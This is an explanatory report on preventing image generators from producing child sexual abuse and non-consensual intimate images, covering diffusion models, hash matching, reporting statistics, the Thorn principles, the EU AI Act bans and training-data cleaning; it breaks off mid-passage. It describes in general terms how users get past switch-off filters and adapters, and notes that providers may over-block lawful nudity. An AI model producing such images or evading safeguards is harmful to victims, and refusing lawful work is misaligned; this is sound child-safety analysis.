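# Safety by design for image generators: refusal, output filtering and the limits of detecting synthetic abuse images

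## How image generators work and how they are misused

An image generator is a model that makes or edits images from text, another image, or both. Illustrators, advertisers and hobbyists use these models, but so do people who want sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent to them. Developers can try to prevent a generator from producing such images by filtering its training data, altering the trained model, refusing requests, or checking outputs before the user sees them. Platforms, hotlines and police deal with images already in circulation, and some of their tools are designed to detect whether an image is AI-generated. How far these measures can succeed depends on how the generators work and whose computers they run on.

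### From noise to picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the request. It acquires this ability from a simple exercise, repeated over a very large collection of captioned pictures. The training program takes a picture and mixes in random noise:

noisy picture = a × original + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

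The picture is barely speckled when a is close to 1 and unrecognisable when a is close to 0. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. The program calculates the error as the squared difference between this estimate and the noise it added, then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce that error.

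To make a new image, the program starts with random noise, uses the network to estimate that noise, subtracts part of the estimate, and repeats the process, typically a few dozen times. Broad shapes appear before details. Most systems work on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end, which reduces the computation needed.

Text steers the process at every step. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the request into lists of numbers, and the denoising network takes these in along with the noisy picture. To strengthen the pull of the words, the program usually makes two estimates, one with the text and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

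guided estimate = estimate without text + w × (estimate with text − estimate without text)

When w is 1, the text has its ordinary effect. Larger values make the picture match the request more closely, but the results are somewhat less varied. Some methods for removing a concept from a model reverse this formula to push the image away from a description.

A trained model can also combine things that never appeared together in its training pictures, such as an astronaut and a horse. This complicates abuse prevention, because a model may be able to depict something that none of its training pictures showed.

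Image editing uses the same process as generation but starts from an existing photograph. The program can add a moderate amount of noise to the photograph and then remove it, guided by a text prompt, so that the result keeps the original layout. It can also regenerate one region and leave the rest unchanged. Many newer models take the photograph together with a written instruction about what to change. In each case the likeness of a real person comes from the uploaded photograph, so the model can reproduce it even if its training data included no images of that person. A provider that checks only the text of a request therefore misses the source of the likeness.

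Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of pictures so that it gets better at a particular subject or style. Changing all the weights takes a lot of memory and produces a file as large as the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers, while a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows contain 16,000 between them. The resulting LoRA adapter is a small file that people can share and load on top of the base model.

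Most adapters are for things like drawing styles. But the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organisation whose analysts find abuse images online and get them removed, warns in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that they can also be used to reproduce the likeness of a specific child. The IWF says this takes little skill or money and only a small set of pictures.

### Who controls the safeguards

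A hosted service runs on the provider's computers, so the provider sees every request and every output. It can refuse a request, block a finished image, suspend an account and report a crime, and when it fixes a weakness, the fix reaches all users at once. No technical barrier prevents the provider from doing these things, so whether it does them depends on its willingness and competence.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Its developer does not see what users request or generate, and cannot recall copies of the model. The developer may ship a filter with it, but the filter runs on the user's machine, and the user can turn it off. The developer controls only what goes into the weights before release, and later fine-tuning can undo some of that.

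Hosted services and open-weight models overlap. A company that runs someone else's open-weight model for its own customers is operating a hosted service and has all the powers of a host. Sites that distribute models and adapters also have some control, since they choose what to carry.

### The images at issue

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images and video of the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, whether photographed, altered or generated. The legal boundary varies by country. UK law treats a generated image like a photograph if viewers cannot distinguish it from one, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Cartoons and other plainly non-photographic images are also illegal there, but under a separate category. Some EU member states do not yet outlaw AI-generated abuse imagery.

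A non-consensual intimate image is a sexual or nude image of a real person that somebody makes or shares without that person's consent. The term is mostly used for adults, because an image of a child is CSAM if it meets the legal definition, regardless of consent. Apparent age and nudity are visible in a picture but consent is not, so a filter for non-consensual images of adults has to rely on other signs, such as whether the user uploaded a photograph of a real person and asked for a sexual version of it.

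Some synthetic abuse images show fictional children, who do not correspond to any single living person, although the model may have learned from photographs of real children. Others are altered photographs of real children or adults, such as those made by "nudify" apps, which produce a fake nude from an ordinary picture. *Generative AI (GAI)*, a summary by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender generated one to use as blackmail. Classmates make such images too. In the UK, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove. The service received 420 reports of images that the child believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The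 figures include images made with ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

In the remaining form of misuse, offenders make new images of known victims from pictures of abuse that was photographed years ago. The IWF often sees these images, and has found subscription sites offering customised models of children, some clearly based on known victims. The person depicted may by now be an adult, who learns that fabricated images of them are circulating alongside those of the real abuse.

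### Recognising an image that is already known

Hash matching is the standard tool for detecting photographed CSAM. A program reduces an image to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Platforms can check uploads this way without keeping the abuse images. An exact (cryptographic) hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. A perceptual hash records coarser features, so a resized or recompressed copy gets a similar fingerprint. Two images count as a match when their perceptual hashes differ by less than a set threshold. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

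According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025 the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. Matching files against the list suits material that circulates for years. Of the 29.4 million images companies sent to NCMEC in 2025, only 48 per cent were unique, and pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over two decades.

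A newly generated image won't match any entry on a hash list, even if its subject closely resembles that of a known picture, because nobody has reviewed it yet. Once analysts find it, they can add its hash, as the IWF does for realistic generated images, and later copies are then as easy to catch as copies of a photograph. But a generator can produce another unlisted image in seconds.

### Two questions about an unknown image

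Recognising new material requires a model that analyses the image itself. A content classifier estimates whether an image shows prohibited content, whatever its origin, while a synthetic-image detector estimates whether an image was machine-made, whatever it shows. People often conflate the two as "AI abuse detection", but a generated landscape should trigger only the detector, and a photograph of abuse only the classifier.

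A company that runs an image generator has no use for a synthetic-image detector when checking its output, because every image is synthetic and the company needs to know what it depicts. Where the law bans realistic generated images as well as photographs, a platform deciding whether to remove an upload also has little need to know its origin. Origin matters most to investigators, because a photograph may show a child who needs rescue, and time spent on a fictional child is lost. It also matters in court, where some offenders now claim that genuine evidence of abuse was AI-generated, a tactic the IWF calls the "deepfake defence".

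Altered photographs are hard to classify as either real or machine-made because the face may be real and the body generated. An investigator who takes a detector's "machine-made" result to mean that no real child is depicted would be wrong in such a case. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that Childlight, a child-safety research institute, wants separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered depictions of identifiable children, and mixtures of real and synthetic material.

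### How much of it there is

IWF's figures come closest to a count of images, because its analysts look at each image and decide whether it is criminal under UK law. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that they confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than the 4,512 confirmed in the whole of 2025. IWF has also published a 2025 total of 4,586, which would make the rise 38 per cent.

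These totals cover still images only. IWF's count of AI-generated videos grew far faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Generated material still made up only about 1 per cent of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF recorded in 2025. All these figures cover only what one hotline found and assessed, so they provide little information about images that stay on private computers, and they can change when analysts look in different places.

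The American numbers are much larger, but they measure something else. US law requires online companies to report suspected CSAM they become aware of to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. It breaks down the 2025 figure as follows, with most numbers rounded down.

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
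|---|---|
| Submissions by Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies found in training data (other submissions) | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |
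| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 |

The largest row counts reports from Amazon's scan of training data for known abuse images, not reports of generated images. Amazon (2026) later told the US Senate that nearly all the matches were false. Of the remaining rows, only the 7,000 reports of generating or possessing are clearly about AI-generated CSAM, and they make up less than half a per cent of the total. The next two rows describe what users did or tried to do with a file, and an attempt may not have produced an image. NCMEC adds these three rows together to get its figure of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material.

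The rows below Amazon's add up to about 330,000, some 70,000 short of the 400,000 that should remain. EconoTimes puts the number of reports with too little detail at more than 200,000, not 133,000, which would explain the gap if correct.

Confusion over reports of AI-generated CSAM begins with NCMEC's reporting form. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, a complaint published in January 2026, the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn pointed out that the form had a single box marked "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical documentation, a tick means that a file is believed to contain AI-generated content. But companies also ticked the box for old abuse photographs in training data, text requests for CSAM, and known images that users had uploaded as part of a prompt. The totals did not separate these uses, and for half a year the press and members of Congress mistook Amazon's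 submissions for a large number of AI-generated images.

The growth rate is ambiguous in the same way. Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) gives a headline rise of 8,411 per cent in "reports of AI-generated CSAM". This is the increase from 4,700 reports to roughly 400,000, so it excludes Amazon's submissions but includes reports in which AI's role is unknown. Companies could not flag individual files as AI-generated until October 2023, and some of the increase since then may be due to more flagging.

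A report to NCMEC's tipline may contain many files or only a chat. The 158,000 images and videos that NCMEC's own staff labelled as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025 are therefore a better guide to volume than the number of reports, though they include only material that reached the tipline. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

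## What safety by design requires of developers

Safety by design requires developers to consider foreseeable abuse while designing a product, build in protections before release instead of waiting until people have been harmed, and maintain those protections after release. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, began promoting the idea for online services in general in 2018 and later published a position statement on generative AI.

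In April 2024 two US non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, adapted safety by design to AI that generates text, images, video or audio. Thorn develops technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human is a network of people working on responsible technology. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) cites eSafety's work as a source and sets out 23 measures in three stages: develop, deploy and maintain. Seven companies helped write it, including Stability AI, Amazon's cloud AI division and the model-sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face. The paper rates the expected impact of each measure as "significant" or "incremental", but these ratings are estimates and are not based on any measured fall in abuse. Thorn also has a stake in the recommendations because they include its own detection product, Safer.

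### Develop, deploy, maintain

During development, the main task is to keep abuse images out of the training data. Developers should avoid sources known to contain them, scan the rest with hash matching and classifiers, and report what they find. Because a model can combine things it has seen separately, developers of open models should also make their best efforts not to mix pictures of children with adult sexual content in the training data. Throughout development, and within the limits the law sets, developers should use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, so that a request that succeeds against one version is less likely to succeed against the next.

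These measures can have several drawbacks. Excessive cleaning of training data can make a model worse at harmless tasks. Automated tools may find abuse images of light-skinned children more readily than those of dark-skinned children. Cultures also differ on what counts as unacceptable content. People who review the material or test models may suffer lasting trauma, so employers need to provide psychological support.

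At deployment, a provider that can see requests and outputs should check both. The authors recommend this only for closed models. They also want whoever hosts a model to assess it first, using this scale:

| Category | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot generate CSAM |
| 2a | Generates it when explicitly asked |
| 2b | Generates it inadvertently, without an explicit request |
| 2c | Someone has optimised it for generating CSAM |

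A host should refuse category 2c models. It should keep 2a and 2b models off its platform until they have safeguards. If a model can't practically be fixed, the host should offer it only through a hosted service with filters and no downloads. Sites that carry thousands of other people's models may be unable to test them all. The paper allows such sites to rely on the child-safety section of the model card, a short description that the developer fills in. This is a weak check because someone who has trained a model for abuse has no reason to answer truthfully.

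The main drawback at this stage is false positives. A stricter filter catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent images and may lead to false accusations. Thorn and its co-authors recommend human review of serious decisions and a way to appeal.

Maintenance covers what happens after release. Search engines should delist services that "nudify" pictures of children. Hosts should check model files against cryptographic hashes of known category 2c models, though this finds only exact copies. They should also assess models they accepted before they had any checks. Another measure, rated "significant", is to tick the generative-AI box when reporting a file to NCMEC. Pfefferkorn later criticised this box as ambiguous, so companies could follow the advice and still produce misleading statistics. Bias and false positives remain a problem at this stage too.

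The paper focuses on AI developers, model hosts, data hosts, social platforms and search engines. It states that this leaves out app stores, domain registrars and companies that rent out computing power.

### The pledges and their results

According to Thorn (2024), ten companies committed to the principles in April 2024: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Stability AI, Metaphysic and Civitai. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined in July. Teleperformance, an outsourcing company that moderates content for others, promised to help its clients meet the principles. Hugging Face and Inflection, which helped write the paper, are not listed as signatories.

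The companies also agreed to publish documentation of their progress. The announcement contains no common metrics, deadlines or penalties, so a signatory could decide for itself what to count. The paper treats independent audits as a future opportunity, separate from its recommended measures.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (October 2025), the first annual progress update, reports that companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models built to create child abuse imagery, and filtered several training datasets. They also showed users millions of warning messages and sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports, covering AI-generated and other material.

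These figures show that some companies put the measures into practice on a large scale. They don't establish Thorn's conclusion that safety by design is effective when companies implement it rigorously. The companies supplied the data, and Thorn did not verify it. Nobody knows how many attempts succeeded, and a high number of blocked requests may mean good filters, many abusers, or both.

The update is more specific about what companies had not done:

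- Some cleaned their training data with general filters for adult content, which can miss CSAM. Too few had dealt with the risk that a model combines innocent pictures of children with adult sexual content.
- Almost no open-source releases had a durable way of marking images as AI-generated.
- Model-sharing sites did not consistently assess uploads, and search engines did not consistently delist abusive tools.
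- Thorn saw no meaningful measures to stop people using coding assistants to build nudification apps.

Most of these gaps concern open models or the sites that distribute them. This is consistent with developers having less control over open-weight models than over hosted services. But a simpler explanation for the gaps in hosting and search is that those companies could act and often did not.

Thorn has tried to give the principles more force. In September 2025 a working group at IEEE, the engineering body responsible for the Wi-Fi standards, voted to send a draft child-safety standard to ballot. Thorn also contributed to the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, and says its input helped secure a commitment that companies document how they remove CSAM from training data. Both are still guidance, and a company that never signed the pledge or the code could ignore them.

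### From pledge to legal duty

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, did not originally include a specific ban on systems that generate sexual abuse images. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed in May 2026 to add one through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

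The new Article 5(1)(bb) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. The official text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, has separate conditions for providers, who put a system on the market or into service, and deployers, who use it. A provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

banned = made for this purpose, OR (foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, AND without adequate safeguards)

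The alternative in brackets matters most for ordinary companies because it doesn't require intent to produce abuse material. Regulators look at the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions to decide whether such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". If it is, the provider needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it, and must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material.

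Recital 12 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives examples of safeguards: cleaned data, refusal training, checks on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions, and systems for detecting and reporting abuse. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles, are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the law. Many of these safeguards also appear in the Thorn paper, but companies that once adopted them voluntarily may now need them to sell their products lawfully.

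Under the same recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse material. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to circumvent them that need no significant technical modification. A provider therefore needs evidence that its filters work, and a filter good enough at release may become inadequate as better ones appear.

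### How the test applies

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose image generator on its own computers. It checks requests and uploaded photographs, filters outputs and suspends abusive accounts. If the model can depict both children and nudity, abuse material is foreseeable, so whether the company complies depends on how well these safeguards work. A single abuse image getting through would probably not prove a breach, because the outcome has to be reproducible and, under the recital, it is enough to reduce the likelihood of such material sufficiently. But if users find a reliable way around the filter and the company does nothing after learning of it, the safeguards no longer meet the test.

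If the company ran the same model without filters or other protection, ordinary requests could repeatedly produce abuse material without any technical modification. Offering this service in the EU would be illegal even if the company advertised it for greeting cards and prohibited abuse in its terms of use. A model that could not depict nudity might still be legal, because cleaned training data counts as a safeguard. Regulators were also concerned with weak safeguards on a hosted service when they began investigating Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026, before this ban existed.

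An open-weight model that someone has altered is harder to judge because several people may be responsible for different things. The original developer has a good defence if it cleaned the training data, tested the model and released it with safeguards, and if producing abuse material then required significant technical modification, such as extensive retraining. A filter that any user can switch off with a trivial change offers much less protection, both legally and in practice.

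A LoRA adapter falls between these cases. It changes how the model behaves, which seems like a significant modification, but loading one takes little skill. The regulation does not define "significant", so the original developer cannot yet be sure which case applies to a model that becomes dangerous only with an adapter.

Someone who alters a model to specialise it for CSAM and offers it on the EU market is providing a system made for that purpose, so safeguards are irrelevant. A company that runs the altered model for paying customers must meet the same test as any other hosted service. The AI Act leaves a gap for private individuals, because it covers supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, and its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. An offender who alters a model at home and keeps it there is therefore mainly a matter for criminal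 law.

### The ban on nudification systems

The companion provision, Article 5(1)(ba), covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented to their creation. The test for providers is the same, so the provision applies to general-purpose editors with inadequate safeguards as well as "nudify" apps.

The CSAM ban includes wholly synthetic material and has no exception for consent, whereas the nudification ban applies only to images of a real, identifiable adult or child. The nudification ban also excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, but it still covers a realistic face or body in an unrealistic setting, such as on the moon.

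Edits to an existing intimate image, such as brightening it or replacing its background, are allowed if they do not increase exposure or change the sexual activity shown. Virtual clothing try-ons and medical simulations are also outside the ban if they expose no intimate parts or the person has consented. Under Recital 12, the provider of a system intended to produce intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box where the user merely asserts that the person has consented would probably not be enough.

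National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce both bans. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the first day, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading. App stores, which the Thorn paper had left for later, are often the main way people get these products.

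Early compliance appears poor. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU. The article appeared one day after the bans began to apply, so it is weak evidence of their eventual effect, but it does show that the operators of these websites had not withdrawn in advance, despite several months' notice.

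### Laws aimed at images and purpose-built tools

Most older rules take effect only once an image exists. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises EU law, which sets no fixed deadline, and notes that the UK has also adopted a 48-hour limit.

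A deadline helps victims only after they have found the image and reported it. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes. The headline figure is one in six women members, but the researchers found live manipulated images of only eight people, all women. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages that placed a link to a nudification app beside the person's biography or portrait. A removal law offers little help with such a page because the abusive image may not exist yet. The ban can apply to the linked app, but the researchers want it to cover gateway pages explicitly.

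The UK's crime and policing legislation also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Police can act against someone who has such a model even if they find no image made with it. This fills part of the gap that the AI Act leaves for private individuals, but the offence is aimed at models made or adapted for abuse, so it does not make a general-purpose generator with poor filters illegal.

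The EU is preparing a similar criminal rule. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international association of abuse-reporting hotlines, describes a provisional agreement in June 2026 to update the EU directive on child sexual abuse. The updated directive would cover AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM. It still needs formal adoption, and each member state must then write it into national law.

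Even with these laws, images still need to be removed, because banning a generator leaves the images it has already made in circulation. For this reason, the IWF argued in March 2026 that the EU should both prevent generation and preserve detection. EU rules that let companies voluntarily scan for CSAM have since been reinstated until April 2028.

### Objections to the legal duty

Before legislators settled the text of the EU ban, critics worried that it would leave liability vague. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, asked for a clear definition of when the ban would apply to an image, video or audio editor. It wanted the ban to cover only systems whose providers lacked adequate safeguards and also took no corrective action. The final wording appears stricter, because a provider needs measures both to prevent abuse and to correct it.

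Recital 12 ties "adequate" to the state of the art and to demonstrable results, but it sets no minimum recall for a filter and no maximum rate of successful misuse. Legislators had a reason to avoid a number, which would soon be out of date and might encourage companies to do no more than meet it. Without one, though, a company acting in good faith can't know beforehand whether its safeguards suffice. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Until they are final, this uncertainty is a serious defect in a rule with such large fines.

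Specialised classifiers, expert testers and constant monitoring cost money, which is a particular problem for small developers. AlgorithmWatch also warned that the ban could have unintended effects on open-source AI. In response, the recitals require only measures that are reasonable for the specific system, and any corrective action must take its release strategy into account. A developer who has published a model's weights would not have to recall every copy, which would be impossible. The AI Act also limits fines for small and medium-sized firms to the lower of the two maximum amounts. Yet a small firm's safeguards must match the state of the art, which larger companies largely determine. Shared resources, such as the open collection of cleaned training data that the Thorn paper proposes, would reduce the burden more directly than a lower fine.

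The objection about lawful expression concerns nudity in art, satire and consensual adult material. AlgorithmWatch wanted the ban to generally exclude depictions of people who do not exist. Legislators did this for adults by limiting the nudification ban to identifiable people, but not for children, because the restrictions also cover synthetic CSAM. According to Recital 14, the restrictions are proportionate because the nudification ban covers only realistic depictions made without consent.

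That answers the charge that the law itself prohibits ordinary artistic nudes. Cautious providers still have an incentive to block them, because allowing an unlawful picture may cost millions and there is no penalty under these provisions for refusing a lawful one. Human review and appeals can correct some wrongful refusals, but the regulation does not require providers of image generators to offer either.

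## Keeping abuse images out of the training data

Removing abuse images from the training data is one of the few safeguards that can still have some effect after a developer releases an open-weight model, because the training images have already shaped its weights. Abuse images in the data can help a model produce more of them, and repeated copies of one image can reinforce the likeness of a particular victim.

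### From collection to removal

Most large image collections come from the web, so a developer can start by excluding sites known to carry abuse material, for example by using the IWF's list of web addresses. Thorn also advises developers to know their sources and document how they checked them.

Hash matching finds known abuse images, and a content classifier scores the rest of the dataset. The developer removes every match and everything that scores above a chosen threshold. The law in many countries bars engineers and researchers from searching for such images, so a hotline usually checks what the classifier flagged.

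All this should happen before training starts. Thorn wants developers to report confirmed CSAM to the authorities and preserve it as evidence where the law requires or permits this. If the dataset came from somebody else, developers should also tell its curators, because others may be using the same data.

Developers sometimes learn that a dataset contains abuse images only after training a model on it. Deleting the images then does not change the finished model. The developer can train a new model on cleaned data, edit the existing one, or withdraw it. Retraining is the most thorough remedy but the most expensive. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that training the first Stable Diffusion models, an early family of open-weight image generators, took hundreds of graphics processors and tens of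 thousands of processor-hours.

### LAION-5B

The best-known late discovery of abuse images involved LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web. Each link came with a caption and computed scores, including the probability that the image was unsafe for work. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, did not distribute the images, so anyone training a model had to download them from the original sites. Stability AI trained the Stable Diffusion models on images from parts of the list.

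LAION had tried to filter out illegal material with keywords and its own image analysis. Researchers had suspected for some time that abuse images remained, but nobody had measured how many. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began to do so in September 2023 and published the results that December as Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

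1. Thiel took the links with the highest "unsafe" scores and sent them to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service. PhotoDNA fetched the pictures and compared them with known abuse images, so the researchers never downloaded or viewed them.
2. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which may lawfully examine such material, checked the matches and discarded false ones.
3. Each confirmed image served as the starting point for a similarity search. The search compared lists of numbers that represent what a picture shows, and returned the pictures with the closest numbers. In one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. PhotoDNA then checked the new candidates.
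4. A classifier made by Thorn looked for abuse images that were not on any list, and C3P reviewed those with the highest scores.
5. Finally, Thiel compared the exact hashes stored with the dataset against a list from NCMEC.

This process found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. The confirmed images were about one in 5.8 million entries. But roughly 30 per cent of the links Thiel checked no longer worked, so models trained earlier may have learned from abuse images he could not examine. His "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

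LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist rather than from Stanford, which had known about the problem for weeks or months, and that this had delayed the removal.

If the cleaned version had left out only the illegal links, anyone could have compared it with the old list and used the missing entries as a directory of abuse images. LAION (2024) therefore removed far more than the illegal material. It compared its stored hashes with more than 16 million from the IWF and C3P, as well as others from Thiel, and found 2,236 matching links. It deleted these along with about 65 million other entries that had very high "unsafe" scores and suspicious keywords. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries, including most sexual content. LAION released both in August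 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. Researchers with an old copy can delete everything absent from the new list without learning which links were illegal.

LAION overstates its finding when it calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that this refutes claims of many thousands of links. The number is an upper bound only for images on LAION's partners' lists in July 2024, and LAION matched exact hashes, which miss resized copies. The number therefore doesn't rule out Thiel's higher guess, though there is no firm evidence for that guess either.

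Cleaning the dataset also did not change existing models. Thiel's report recommended withdrawing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, but thousands of derivatives were already circulating. At the end of December 2023, he knew of no platform that had removed them. Stability AI said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Thiel told Hendrix that the earliest models had nevertheless learned from material with high "unsafe" scores.

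### Amazon's scan

By 2025 several large developers were scanning their training data. Google and OpenAI found suspected CSAM and reported it, while Anthropic said it had not reported any from its own data. Amazon's AI division reported far more, sending NCMEC 30,759 reports in 2024 and 380,000 in the first half of 2025.

A Bloomberg investigation from January 2026, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, reported that Amazon had scanned training images by comparing them with hashes of known CSAM showing real victims. Nearly all the reports came from outside data, including the public web, and Amazon removed the flagged files before training. It set a loose threshold for a match to avoid missing anything, and acknowledged that this produced "a high percentage of false positives".

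Some arithmetic shows how large that percentage can be. Suppose a dataset has 5.8 billion images, of which 2,200 are known abuse images, roughly as in LAION-5B. If the threshold is so loose that one harmless image in 10,000 also matches, the scan will flag 580,000 harmless images:

precision = 2,200 / (2,200 + 580,000) ≈ 0.4 per cent

These are not Amazon's figures, but they show why a threshold can suit cleaning training data but not reporting. The developer loses only 0.01% of its harmless pictures, which hardly matters for training. An analyst who received the same matches as reports would have to go through more than 250 to find a genuine one. Amazon could have removed everything above the loose threshold and reported only closer matches or those a reviewer had confirmed. However, the US duty to report suspected CSAM may encourage companies to report too much.

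Even when a match was genuine, nobody could use the report to have the image taken down, trace the person who posted it or look for the child. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the file, its hash or any information about where Amazon had found it. Other companies sent far fewer reports from their AI work, but those had enough detail for NCMEC to pass them on to the police.

Amazon replied that it had warned NCMEC about this in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel. According to its statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the scanned data came from third parties and lacked the necessary details. Amazon used a separate channel to keep these reports from diluting its more useful ones. The third-party sourcing may explain why the origin was missing, but not why the hashes were, since Amazon needed a hash to make each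 match.

The public misunderstanding began in July 2025, when the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. The headline said AI-generated abuse images were "flooding the internet". At least 78 per cent of the reports to NCMEC came from Amazon's scan, but this was unclear because the tick box on NCMEC's form was ambiguous. Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations. She thought Amazon should have explained its scan in a few sentences at the start, and asked why NCMEC had not pressed for an explanation when the AI division's reports rose from 84 a day to more than 2,000.

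NCMEC answered that it was already modernising its reporting system, but that even a better form would depend on what companies chose to enter. It had learned of the false positives only a week before. The confusion also gave companies a reason not to check their data, because a company that checked and reported what it found looked like a major source of AI-generated CSAM.

### Why removing illegal images is not enough

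A model may produce abuse images without having seen any, by combining concepts from lawful pictures of children and from adult pornography. In his report, Thiel therefore judged that the CSAM in LAION-5B probably had some influence on models, but did not necessarily add drastically to what they could do by combining the two concepts.

This is why Thorn advises developers of open models not to mix the two in their training data. For models that make people look younger, it recommends leaving out all adult sexual content. A 2024 Thorn case study for Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, cites this mixture and the CSAM in the training data as the two reasons why an early open model was a "uniquely high risk".

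In practice, the developer of a general-purpose model has to remove either images of children or sexual content from the training data. A child is fairly clearly defined as a person under 18, whereas people disagree about what counts as sexually explicit. But removing images of children does nothing for adults whose photographs somebody wants to sexualise, while removing sexual content helps protect both groups. An older experiment removed all people from the data, but the resulting model could not depict anyone, which rules out most ordinary uses.

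### Filtering out children

Creţu and colleagues tested how well a developer could remove images of children from training data. They compared more than 20 automatic methods on a set of 10,000 captioned pictures. The best method found 94 per cent of the pictures of children, but it would also discard 35 per cent of the pictures that showed no child. In a dataset of billions of images, missing 6 per cent of the pictures of children would leave millions of them in the data.

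The researchers then trained models from scratch on two collections, with and without this filter. They could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, which also requires the model to combine two concepts. If each request succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n requests is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

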